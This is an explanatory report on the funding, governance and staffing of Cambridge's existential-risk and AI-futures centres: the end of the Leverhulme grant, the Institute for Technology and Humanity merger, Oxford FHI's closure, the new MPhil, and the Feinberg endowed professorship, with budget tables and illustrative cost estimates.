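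Long grants also have weaknesses. British consumer prices rose by more than a third between 2016 and 2025, so unless the Trust increased its payments, £1 million bought much less research at the end than at the beginning. Most of CFI's core money also had a single end date, whereas CSER's grants ended at different times, so CSER could lose one and keep going on the others.

In the Leverhulme Trust's 2018 round, the University of Oxford told applicants that at least three-quarters of the budget had to go on research staff and that the Trust would not pay overheads, so the host had to provide offices and other support. If similar terms applied to CFI, Cambridge was subsidizing it, just as it subsidized CSER's work on charitable grants.

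### The end of the Leverhulme grant

Neither the Trust nor CFI seems to have published the grant's end date. Price said that the grant was for ten years and that CFI launched in October 2016, which would put the end in October 2026. The grant's actual dates may differ slightly, and universities often get extra time to spend what is left, so some of the money could last into 2027, though it is unlikely to last much longer.

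A second Leverhulme grant of the same kind is unlikely. Under the 2018 terms, the Trust would not normally give follow-on funding, and it was up to the university whether a centre continued beyond its award. CFI's leaders had known from the start that they would need other money. In 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that they would try to build "longer-lasting funding" on top of the ten years of Leverhulme funding.

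No funder appears to have announced a replacement on that scale. CFI has project grants such as Stiftung Mercator's, and in September 2026 the University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* invited donations and partnerships with philanthropists and companies. Of all businesses, technology companies have the most interest in CFI's research, and many of its researchers study them. CFI could soon face the questions about donors' influence that CSER has faced since 2015.

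The partnership has also shrunk. Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) described Oxford's part in CFI as involving Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. That institute closed in 2024, and CFI now lists only Imperial and Berkeley as outside centres, though the Centre for Science and Policy still includes Oxford in its description of the partnership.

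Adams is running CFI through this change. The Institute for Technology and Humanity announced her appointment as executive director and research professor in *Dr Rachel Adams*, and she was in post by July 2026. She also founded and heads the Global Centre on AI Governance, a separate research organization. Cave, CFI's academic director, also co-directs the Institute, so both directors have a second organization to run as CFI's core grant runs out. CFI has kept the pairing of academic and executive directors that CSER started with and gave up when it advertised for a single director in 2022.

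## What changed when the centre joined the Institute for Technology and Humanity in 2023?

On 21 November 2023 the University of Cambridge launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) to bring together CSER, CFI and the Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA). The change affected CSER's administration far more than its research. CSER kept its name, director and subject, and its director still had to raise money. But it now shares a manager and an address with the other two centres, which study AI, and the manager reports to the School of Arts and Humanities.

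CHIA is the most technical of the three: its researchers build AI systems, whereas CSER and CFI mostly study what such systems could do to people. Anna Korhonen, a professor of natural language processing, directs it. At the time of the launch, one of its doctoral students was developing software that lets people with severe motor disabilities type by moving their eyes. Korhonen wanted language technology to reach at least a thousand more languages.

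### The decision and the reasons for it

The University of Cambridge gave academic reasons for the new institute in its launch statement, *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*. Stephen Cave, the first director, argued that earlier waves of technology had made people richer and more numerous but had also done great harm, including through colonial expansion and greenhouse gases. He thought that technology was now changing faster, and that people could steer it only if historians, philosophers and engineers worked together. Governments also needed research on what AI might do in five or ten years, or they would "risk regulating redundant technology". Korhonen wanted the people who develop AI to work alongside those who study its effects.

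These are good reasons to collaborate, but they don't fully explain why the collaboration needed a new institute. CSER and CFI had shared staff and a research programme for years without one. CHIA's engineers and a joint administration were new to them, but the launch statement hardly mentions administration.

It is unclear who first proposed ITH, when the University approved it, or whether CSER had a choice about joining. Cambridge publishes major proposals about its institutions in its official gazette, the Cambridge University Reporter. The *Report of the General Board on the establishment of a Department* (2024), for example, set out the plan for a department of public policy. The General Board does not seem to have published an equivalent report on ITH, perhaps because grouping existing centres did not require one.

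The centres' earlier homes are only partly documented. CSER started within CRASSH, which also supported CFI and already belonged to the School of Arts and Humanities, so CSER seems to have stayed in the same School when it joined the Institute. The Centre for Human-Inspired AI announced that it had "moved homes within the University" but did not name its old home. Korhonen's chair is in modern languages and linguistics, which is also part of the School of Arts and Humanities.

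### Is "merger" the right word?

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) remained a separate centre when it joined the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH), which has three centres, each with its own head and research programme. In its launch notice, ITH called itself an "umbrella structure" for centres that would "continue work in their respective areas". The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence announced that it had joined its "sister centres", and CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023) described CSER as a founding centre. In August 2026 ITH still presented itself as home to three research centres, each under its own name.

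ITH replaced none of its three centres. The General Board proposed a fuller change for Cambridge's Bennett Institute, which the public policy department would expand on and replace.

"Federation" is the more accurate word, although the centres have partly merged their administration. They could also integrate further. Dorian Peters, then an associate director of CFI, hoped at the launch that the Institute would "integrate all the centres even more".

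### Who runs the Institute

Cave was the sole director of the Institute for Technology and Humanity at its launch. By March 2026, its staff directory listed two co-directors, Cave and Korhonen, who also directed CFI and CHIA respectively. CSER's director, S. M. Amadae, was the only centre head without an Institute-wide title.

The Institute does not appear to have explained the change. Korhonen is an established Cambridge professor, whereas the University first appointed Amadae for one year, so the choice may have depended more on security of tenure than on subject. As a result, the leaders of the two AI centres jointly lead the Institute.

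CSER's director sits on ITH's Executive Management Board and is part of its team of directors, according to the 2024 advertisement for the post, which the recruitment site Jobijoba reposted. The board does not seem to have published its membership, voting rules or minutes, so outsiders cannot tell whether CSER could block a decision it opposed. ITH's board may have taken over some of the work of CSER's own Management Board, but neither organisation seems to have said what became of CSER's board.

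Shared administration is easier to document. In June 2026 the University of Cambridge advertised a permanent, full-time post, *Institute Manager* (2026), at £47,389 to £59,966 a year. The manager leads the administrative staff, runs recruitment, supports grant applications and looks after the premises, working with the co-directors but reporting to the deputy secretary of the School. Rachel Burgess held the post in March, so the University was probably looking for her successor.

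Together with the advertisement for CSER's director, this one gives a fair idea of who does what:

| Matter | CSER | The Institute | The School or University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Its deputy director answered questions about the 2024 vacancy | The manager oversees recruitment and staff development | The School's personnel office handled applications |
| Budgets | The director oversees the centre's operations | The manager oversees financial planning | The School supervises the manager; the University sets the School's share of central money |
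| Fundraising | The director raises money and develops projects | The manager supports applications and grant management | The University accepts gifts and administers grants |
| Degrees | The director supports and guides teaching | It offers the three centres' degrees | The University awards the degrees and regulates examinations |

Control over hiring and budgets is therefore divided. CSER's leaders can design a project and persuade a donor to pay for it, but they cannot employ anyone without the Institute and the School. Before CSER joined the Institute, they probably needed CRASSH and the School in the same way, because the University has always been the legal employer. The Institute added a layer of management that CSER shares with two other centres.

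The Institute also does not fully control its degrees. In the Cambridge University Reporter's *Second Joint Report of the Council and the General Board* (2025), the University's governing bodies proposed that faculty boards "or comparable authorities" should appoint most examiners of taught courses from October 2026. The General Board would still appoint the chairs and external examiners. ITH is not a faculty, and it is unclear which body has the faculty board's role for its courses.

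### Six million pounds and one address

According to the manager's advertisement, the Institute spent about £6 million a year. This appears to cover all three centres, but the University has not published a breakdown. If each of the 18 full-time staff on CSER's January 2025 list cost £60,000 a year to employ, the total would be about £1.1 million, or 18% of the Institute's spending. Events, travel and part-time staff would add to that, but CSER probably accounts for well under a third of the spending.

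The £6 million is a figure for spending, not a University grant to the Institute. Much of the money must come from outside funders, such as those who pay for CSER's research.

The Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) is at Level 1, 16 Mill Lane, in central Cambridge. Its *About* page says that "co-locating" the centres encourages collaboration. This is plausible, since people who work near each other hear about each other's seminars and grant applications, but ITH gives no examples of projects that began this way.

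The Institute may have to move. In June 2025 the Cambridge University Reporter described a plan to transfer the site and buildings on the north side of Mill Lane to King's College. The University of Cambridge has since said that 25 of its teams must leave the Mill Lane North buildings by July 2027. It is unclear whether the Institute is one of them. If it is, the University would have to find a single building for the Institute's three centres to keep them together.

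### How Oxford's institute lost its home

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), CSER's close counterpart at Oxford, shows how much damage a bad relationship with a host can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024) called the two sibling institutes with a shared focus on existential risk. He worked at FHI and admits that his history is not unbiased.

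FHI did not close because it ran out of donors. In 2018 it won £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy, and the donation behind the grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the pandemic. But the faculty had limited administrative capacity for hiring, and in 2020 it froze hiring and fundraising at the institute. FHI never spent a large part of the grant.

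The freeze drove out lead researchers and many junior ones. FHI's largest team, which worked on the governance of AI, left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. In late 2023, around the time Cambridge launched ITH, the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024.

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. Sandberg gives the example of a small grant that took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after the funder and the university had already approved it. He also says the institute found it nearly impossible to hire senior researchers whose main discipline was not philosophy, which was a serious problem for a group that studied pandemics and computing.

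FHI's staff accepted some of the blame. Sandberg wrote that they had put too little effort into university politics, had several times misjudged how colleagues elsewhere in Oxford would take their messages, and had kept working informally for too long as the institute grew. Oxford thanked the researchers in public but gave no reason for the closure, so the faculty's account is largely missing. The faculty may have had complaints that Sandberg did not know about or did not include.

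Short contracts made FHI easier to close. Sandberg defended them because they let the institute take a chance on unusual people, and estimated that it offered extensions to only about 30% of those it hired. But once the faculty wanted the institute to end, it could let the remaining staff's contracts expire instead of dismissing them. CSER's fixed-term researchers face the same risk if the School ever stops wanting to keep the centre.

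So far there is no sign of that. CSER's trouble has been nearly the reverse of FHI's, as its host is reasonably friendly but it lacks enough long-term money. Its position in the University also suits its work better. A philosophy faculty may see little reason to hire a biologist, whereas ITH exists partly to bring disciplines together, and its manager reports directly to the School.

An interdisciplinary home does not guarantee good relations with the university, however. FHI began with money and support from the Oxford Martin School, which spanned Oxford's faculties much as ITH is meant to span Cambridge's, and it still ended up in conflict with a single faculty. A group can also work outside a university. FHI's AI governance team left and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, which did very well on Sandberg's account. A university home is most valuable when the university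 will let a centre hire people and spend its grants. Otherwise, a group with rich donors may do better outside.

### Teaching, administrators and standing

CSER probably gained most in teaching. When ITH opened, CFI already had a part-time master's course in AI ethics going into its fourth year and had just launched a full-time one, so CSER had experienced colleagues in the same institute while it prepared its own MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience. By July 2026, Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge* listed four master's courses and a doctoral programme across the three centres. CSER had taught no degree in its first eight years, though it is hard to know whether it could have started the MPhil without the Institute.

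In the version of the 2024 advertisement on CSER's website, the University of Cambridge explained that the director's term was one year because it wanted time to make the case for a permanent directorship, "conditional on the success" of the new MPhil. It also explained that the post was vacant because Columbia had offered Matthew Connelly a job as vice dean for AI initiatives. A shortage of money is therefore a less likely reason for the short term, since the University was prepared to consider making the post permanent, but only if CSER could show that it was useful as a teaching institution.

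The administrative gain is less certain. CSER had long been short of administrators, and it now has access to an institute manager on a permanent contract. But four of the CSER staff missing from the Institute's 2026 list were managers or administrators. They may have left for unrelated reasons, or the Institute may have needed fewer people once three centres shared an office. CSER now seems to have fewer managers who work only for the centre.

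Cambridge has also associated itself more firmly with the subject. Deborah Prentice, the vice-chancellor, spoke at the launch and praised the Institute for trying to keep technology within human control. Martin Rees and Gillian Tett, the provost of King's College, also spoke. This could reasonably reassure a donor deciding whether to endow something at CSER, but the conditional offer of a permanent directorship is a better guide to the University's commitment than speeches, which are easy to make.

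### Has AI crowded out the other risks?

CSER is now the only one of the Institute's three centres that is not mainly about AI, and journalists immediately noticed the emphasis on AI. ITV's *University of Cambridge launches AI research centre to ensure technology benefits humanity* (2023) left CSER's other subjects out of its headline. The BBC's *Cambridge University launches Institute for Technology and Humanity* called the Institute a new centre for AI and technology, but also mentioned research on volcanoes and Covid-19.

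Later evidence suggests the same. Four of the five programmes that Mapping the Arts and Humanities lists are about AI, as are five of the 11 subject tags on its entry. None of the tags refers to pandemics, climate change or nuclear war. The Institute's stated mission concerns "technological transformations", which covers engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons more easily than volcanic eruptions.

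This affects how CSER appears to outsiders, and perhaps which donors approach the Institute, but it does not seem to have changed what the centre studies. Since joining, CSER has advertised a biosecurity vacancy (2025) and produced a nuclear textbook (2026). Its MPhil covers global risk in general, although the launch statement mentioned plans only for courses on the ethics of technology, robotics and human-centred AI.

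How much autonomy CSER lost is harder to judge. There is no public record of the Institute rejecting a CSER project or moving CSER's grant money to another centre. The two co-directors could still favour their own fields when choosing which applications to support or which posts to request from the School, and such decisions would rarely be made public. CSER's best protection is its own grants, because donors usually restrict them to a stated purpose.

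### Pressure on the School's budget

When CSER joined ITH, it became more dependent on services that central University money may help fund, just as that money was becoming scarcer. According to the Cambridge University Reporter's *Report of the Council recommending the budget and allocations from the Chest* (2026), the teaching and research side of the University had a deficit of £53 million in 2024–25. The University cut allocations from the Chest, its central fund, by 5% after inflation over two years, and has largely kept those cuts in place for 2026–27.

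The School of Arts and Humanities has felt this. The University of Cambridge's *Chest income and expenditure* gives its annual spending from the Chest:

| Year | School's Chest spending | Status of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | £27.7 million | Actual |
| 2024–25 | £28.5 million | Actual |
| 2025–26 | £28.7 million | Budget |
| 2026–27 | £29.5 million | Draft budget |

Spending rises by 6.5% over the period, compared with 7.7% across all six Schools. If it had grown by 3% a year, the rate the University now uses for staff costs, it would reach about £30.3 million in 2026–27. Part of the increase comes from the budget for language students' years abroad, which the University transferred to the School in 2025–26. The proposed allocation for 2026–27 is £29.2 million, about £300,000 below the draft budget. The University is holding money centrally to cover such gaps, and may release it during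 the year to Schools that raised their tuition fees, depending on how many students enrol and what they pay.

The School does not appear to have published how it divided the cuts, and there is no evidence that ITH lost a post because of them. Researchers on outside grants are partly protected, because Chest figures exclude research activity. Administration and teaching, which CSER hoped to gain from the Institute, are more exposed.

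Since August 2025, as another savings measure, the University has taken 5% of each department's share of research overheads, which reduces a typical share from 20% to 19%. This will barely affect CSER, because most of its known grants carry no such share.

Master's courses are in a stronger position. The Cambridge University Reporter forecasts that the Chest will receive £38 million more in tuition fees in 2026–27 than the previous year's budget assumed, partly because the University expects more master's students. From 2027–28 the University will plan budgets under a system that credits income to the institutions that earn it. If CSER's course recruits well, its fees will give the School a financial reason to keep funding the centre.

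## How far has the centre moved from fixed-term grants to permanent posts?

CSER has gained a degree course and the promise of an endowed professorship, but by late 2026 nobody appeared to hold a permanent academic post there. Every teaching job the University advertised at CSER between 2024 and 2026 was fixed-term, and the University does not seem to have advertised or filled the professorship. The director's job may become permanent if the course does well.

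### The MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience

The course took its first students in October 2025. Full-time students finish in nine months and part-time students in 21, according to Prospects' *Global Risk and Resilience*, an entry in a British careers directory. Applicants need a good upper second-class degree in any subject. The main topics are AI, geopolitics and nuclear weapons, pandemics, and disasters.

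Students take two core modules, with 24 hours of teaching between them, and at least four electives of six hours each. Another eight hours cover methods for thinking about the future. The University of Cambridge assesses them as follows:

| Work | Maximum length | Share of final mark |
|---|---|---|
| Dissertation | 12,000 words | 50% |
| Two essays | 5,000 words each | 20% each |
| Essay on futures methods | 2,500 words | 5% |
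| Presentation of dissertation research | Not stated | 5% |

Each student also gets ten hours of individual supervision. If the centre ran just four electives, a class of 20 would need 48 hours of core teaching and electives and 200 hours of supervision. The students would also submit up to 490,000 words for marking. Most of the work grows with the number of students, so CSER cannot admit more people and keep all the extra fees.

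CSER's *Course Content* describes an earlier version of the course, with two electives instead of the current four and core modules that introduced "existential risk studies". The current modules are called "Fundamentals of Global Risk and Resilience" and "Frontiers in Global Risk and Resilience". The broader name probably appeals to more applicants, especially those who want to work in government or industry. The extra electives make the course more dependent on CSER's research staff, whose interests determine the topics. If a specialist's grant runs out, the centre may lose an elective as well as a researcher.

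The University of Cambridge does not appear to have published the number of students or applicants. It called the course "popular" in an advertisement for another lecturer, but employers usually praise their courses when recruiting. The hiring is better evidence of demand. The University sought a second teaching associate as the first students arrived, an additional assistant professor that winter, and a teaching associate on a longer contract the next summer. This suggests that the course attracted enough interest to justify more staff, though the centre may also have underestimated how many staff it needed from the start.

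Applications for the third class, which starts in October 2027, opened on 9 September 2026 and close on 8 December, according to the University of Cambridge. Applicants from outside Britain can seek a Gates Cambridge Scholarship, which helps CSER because another charity pays the student's fees. The University does not seem to have announced any scholarships reserved for this course.

### How many students would pay for the teachers?

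For an MPhil in public health starting in October 2026, Cambridge set fees of £15,672 for home students and £43,296 for overseas students. CSER's course may cost more or less, so the following calculation is only an illustration.

If the course paid for three assistant professors and two teaching associates, all in the middle of the pay ranges in recent advertisements, they would cost about £310,000 a year. That includes pension contributions and employer's national insurance, which add about 28% to their salaries. The table shows how many students paying the public health fees would cover that cost.

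| Students | Number needed if all fees went to these posts | Number needed if half did |
|---|---|---|
| All from overseas | 8 | 15 |
| Half home, half overseas | 11 | 22 |
| All home | 20 | 40 |

The right-hand column is more realistic because fees also have to support colleges, libraries, examinations and administration. The University has not published how it divides this course's income. However, assistant professors spend much of their time on research, so charging their whole salaries to the course overstates its cost.

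Even on the cautious assumption, a mixed class of about 22 would pay for all five. That is a modest number for a subject with so few competing courses. But this depends heavily on overseas students, who may go elsewhere if visas become harder to get or the pound rises.

Course fees have no set end date, so they suit permanent posts better than research grants do. Fee income falls in a bad year, but the University can predict the fall from the number of applications and offers. At present, fees go into central University funds, so a successful course does not automatically increase CSER's income. The course's success and CSER's income should be more closely linked under the budget system planned for 2027–28.

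### The jobs created for the course

The University began hiring teachers a year before the course opened. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk) x 2* advertised for two people to lead "the world's first full-time postgraduate course in Existential Risk Studies", with funding for four years "in the first instance". CSER had a postgraduate coordinator, Sophie Cray, by January 2025.

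Charlotte Hammer and Alexandru Marcoci probably hold the two posts. Hammer, who specializes in health security, started in January 2025, so the original funding for her job should last until about January 2029. Marcoci works on AI, and the University of Cambridge's *Dr Alexandru Marcoci* lists him as a course director. He had left CSER's staff by January 2025, so the course seems to have brought him back.

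University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* (2025) advertised a third assistant professorship at £47,389 to £59,966 a year, starting no later than September 2026. The University extended the deadline from 18 January to 8 February, perhaps to attract more applicants. This time it had money for three years instead of four, so the contracts did not get longer once the course was running.

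The teaching associates have had less security still. The University of Cambridge's *Teaching Associate (Fixed Term)*, which closed in October 2025, offered a 12-month post. Someone who started that winter would leave partway through teaching their second class. The University of Cambridge's *Unestablished Teaching Associate (Fixed Term)* (2026) offered an improvement, a post funded for three years from 1 November 2026 with a salary of £35,608 to £46,049, but it is still not an established post.

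Other centres in the Institute for Technology and Humanity have moved further towards permanent posts than CSER. The Institute lists Lucius Caviola of CFI as a "University Assistant Professor", the title Cambridge uses for established lecturers at that grade. Ramit Debnath, executive director of the Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence, has the same title, although his lectureship may belong to another department. Belonging to the Institute evidently doesn't prevent a centre from having an established post. CFI has taught master's students for several years longer than CSER, which may have helped it argue for such a post.

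Lecturers can also attract research money. CSaP's *Dr Alexandru Marcoci* lists Marcoci as co-investigator of Evidence Exchange. UKRI, the national research funding agency, funds the programme, which helps British policymakers, especially in local government, use academic research. The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate* (2026) advertised a CSER job on the programme, working under Marcoci until 31 July 2029. If UKRI's usual terms apply, the part of the University that includes CSER will also get some money for overheads, which it rarely gets from charities.

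The University of Cambridge has since added a PhD in Global Risk and Resilience at CSER and is taking applications, with the earliest advertised start in October 2027. Full-time students take three to four years, so the first group will finish in 2030 or 2031. The known funding for all three assistant professors runs out before then. The University will have to extend their contracts, find other supervisors or move the students to another department, which gives it a practical reason to keep at least some of the staff.

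### Why the director's job depends on the course

In 2022 CSER expected its own fundraising to keep a director in office. Two years later, the University of Cambridge instead made a permanent directorship depend on teaching, through the MPhil.

It did not explain the condition further, but the financial reason is fairly clear. A permanent director needs a salary every year until retirement, and no ordinary grant can guarantee that. Cambridge's central funds exist largely to pay for teaching. A popular course would bring the University income and create a continuing need for someone senior to be responsible for the students. Without one, the University would be committing to pay a professor for decades at a centre whose other funding could disappear within a few years.

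The University of Cambridge never defined success, which also makes the condition convenient for it. Success could mean a certain number of students, a surplus after costs, good examination results or enough applications. CSER's staff may know which of these matters, but outsiders cannot tell how close the centre is to meeting the condition. The University left the condition out of the version of the advertisement on its own recruitment site, where applicants would have seen only a one-year job.

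A one-year term was also too short for the University to judge the course. S. M. Amadae became director in March 2025, seven months before the first students arrived, and her original term ended in March 2026, before they could have finished their dissertations. By then the University would have seen only one round of admissions and about five months of teaching. It kept Amadae on, but does not seem to have said whether it has approved a permanent directorship.

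By the end of 2026 the University should know much more, because the first full-time class will have had time to graduate, the second will have started, and applications for the third will be almost complete. If the University has not decided by the time the third class begins, the most likely reason is that the course has not earned enough to pay for a director as well as its lecturers. The University's wider budget cuts could also delay a decision, even if the course is doing well.

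### Carl Feinberg's gift

The endowed Rees Feinberg Professorship of Global Risk does not depend on student numbers. Its donor, Carl Feinberg, had no plan for a chair when he first asked Martin Rees and Matthew Connelly how best to support CSER. The talks then moved to Cambridge in America, the University's US fundraising charity, where Sean Moriarty handled the donation. The University of Cambridge described the gift as a "multi-million-dollar endowment", and neither the University nor Feinberg has given a more exact figure.

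Feinberg also supports theoretical physics, and described both causes as investments in civilization. He mentioned worries about pandemics, AI, nuclear confrontation, climate change, and floods or solar flares that could knock out a region's electricity grid. The professorship's title is similarly broad, so the University could appoint a specialist in almost any of the risks that CSER studies. That is valuable at a centre where grants have often fixed the subject of a post before anyone applied for it.

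The negotiations continued through a change of director. The University of Cambridge's *Spotlight on cultivation* credited the gift to cooperation between Connelly, Amadae, the University's fundraising office and Cambridge in America. Connelly had planned to stay on CSER's advisory board after leaving, and Rees had known Feinberg throughout, so Amadae did not have to build the relationship from nothing. Feinberg asked for the title to include Rees's name.

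Rees called the donation "a step towards establishing CSER as a permanent feature of the University", which is a fair description. Amadae focused more on the momentum it would give the centre's fundraising. Feinberg, more modestly than either, hoped that CSER could continue its work and "maybe even expand its scope somewhat". In Cambridge in America's *An Investment in Civilization*, Moriarty presented Feinberg as the latest of many American donors to support research at Cambridge. CSER seems to have received no comparable gift since then, as of September 2026, when the University of Cambridge was still inviting donations to the centre.

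#### Has the University set up the professorship?

A Cambridge professorship funded by a donor still needs the University's approval. Cambridge University Reporter's *Notices by the General Board* (2024) describes this process for another chair, the Hong Kong Jockey Club Professorship of Global Health. The University's Resource Management Committee approved the case for the chair in November 2023. In January 2024 the General Board proposed to establish it permanently from 1 March, named the department that would have it, and gave the size of the endowment.

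The General Board does not appear to have published a similar notice for the Rees Feinberg Professorship, and the University does not seem to have advertised it or appointed anyone. The University described the chair as "new" in 2025, but that could refer to an agreement with the donor made before the formal steps. Donors often pay large gifts in instalments, and a university may wait until enough money has arrived. CSER may also want to settle the director's position first, since one person could hold both jobs.

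A Rees Feinberg Professor could also direct CSER. The centre would then have a director with a permanent Cambridge chair for the first time since Huw Price, without waiting for the MPhil to bring in enough money for another salary. But the University has not said that it plans this, and running the centre would leave the professor less time for the research that Feinberg wanted to support.

### How large an endowment does one professor need?

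The endowment a post needs is its yearly cost divided by the payout rate, which is the share of the endowment's value paid out each year. The payout rate must be lower than the expected return on the investments, because salaries rise. If pay rises by 3% a year and the fund pays out 4%, the investments have to earn about 7% a year to keep up.

The salary and payout rates in this illustration are assumptions, not the terms of Feinberg's gift. A professor earning £100,000 would cost about £129,000 a year with pension contributions and national insurance. If the University added its usual 30% charge on staff paid from donations, the total would be about £167,000.

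| Yearly payout | Endowment without the charge | Endowment with the charge |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | £4.3 million | £5.6 million |
| 4% | £3.2 million | £4.2 million |
| 5% | £2.6 million | £3.3 million |

The Hong Kong Jockey Club gave about £4.2 million (about $5.6 million at mid-2025 exchange rates), and the General Board said this would fully fund its professorship. That matches the middle estimate that includes the charge, though the exact match is partly luck because a chair in medicine may have different costs.

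Feinberg's "multi-million-dollar" gift could be $2 million or $6 million. At a 4% payout, $2 million would produce about £60,000 a year, less than half of what a professor costs. The University would probably not have named a professorship for that amount unless it expected more money, so the gift is likely to be well above $2 million, though the University could also have promised to cover a shortfall from other funds.

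A permanent post is expensive by CSER's standards. The Future of Life Institute gave the centre $1 million, then worth about £790,000, which probably paid for a five-year directorship. Endowing a professorship with £4.2 million costs more than five times as much. For the same money, CSER could employ ten researchers at £60,000 a year each for seven years, which might well produce more research. The case for the endowment is that after those seven years the centre would still have a professor, who could apply for further grants.

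### Posts and end dates in late 2026

The table includes posts at CSER that the University advertised or listed recently, but it is not a full staff list. It assumes that the University filled the jobs it advertised in 2026, although most of the appointments have not been announced. One of these jobs is a research post on environmental risks, for which CSER has funding from the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment, an American charity. CSaP's *Jessica Bland* still names Bland as deputy director, but she was missing from the Institute's staff list earlier in the year, so the table marks the holder of that post as uncertain.

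Apart from the 12-month teaching job, all the posts with known or estimated end dates finish between September 2028 and October 2029, even though the University created the three assistant professorships and the longer teaching post at different times. It may have arranged this so that it could review the course as a whole, with results from four classes by the summer of 2029. But a bad year for applications just before the review could put most of CSER's teaching jobs at risk at the same time.

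| Post | Holder | Source of money | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | S. M. Amadae | Not published | Not published; first term ended in March 2026 |
| Deputy director | Uncertain | Not published | Not published |
| Rees Feinberg Professor | None announced | Feinberg's endowment | None, once the University sets up the post |
| Assistant professor, health security | Charlotte Hammer | Not published; probably created for the MPhil | About January 2029 |
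| Assistant professor, AI | Alexandru Marcoci | Not published; probably created for the MPhil | Probably 2029 |
| Additional assistant professor | None announced | Not published; includes teaching on the MPhil | About August 2029 |
| Teaching associate, three years | None announced | Not published; created for the MPhil | October 2029 |
| Teaching associate, 12 months | None announced | Not published; created for the MPhil | By early 2027, unless extended |
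| Research assistant or associate, Evidence Exchange | None announced | UKRI | 31 July 2029 |
| Research associate, environmental risks | None announced | Grantham Foundation | 30 September 2028 |
| Assistant research professor | Shahar Avin | Not published | Not published |
| Research associate, infectious disease | Anthony Torres-Ruesta | Not published | Not published |
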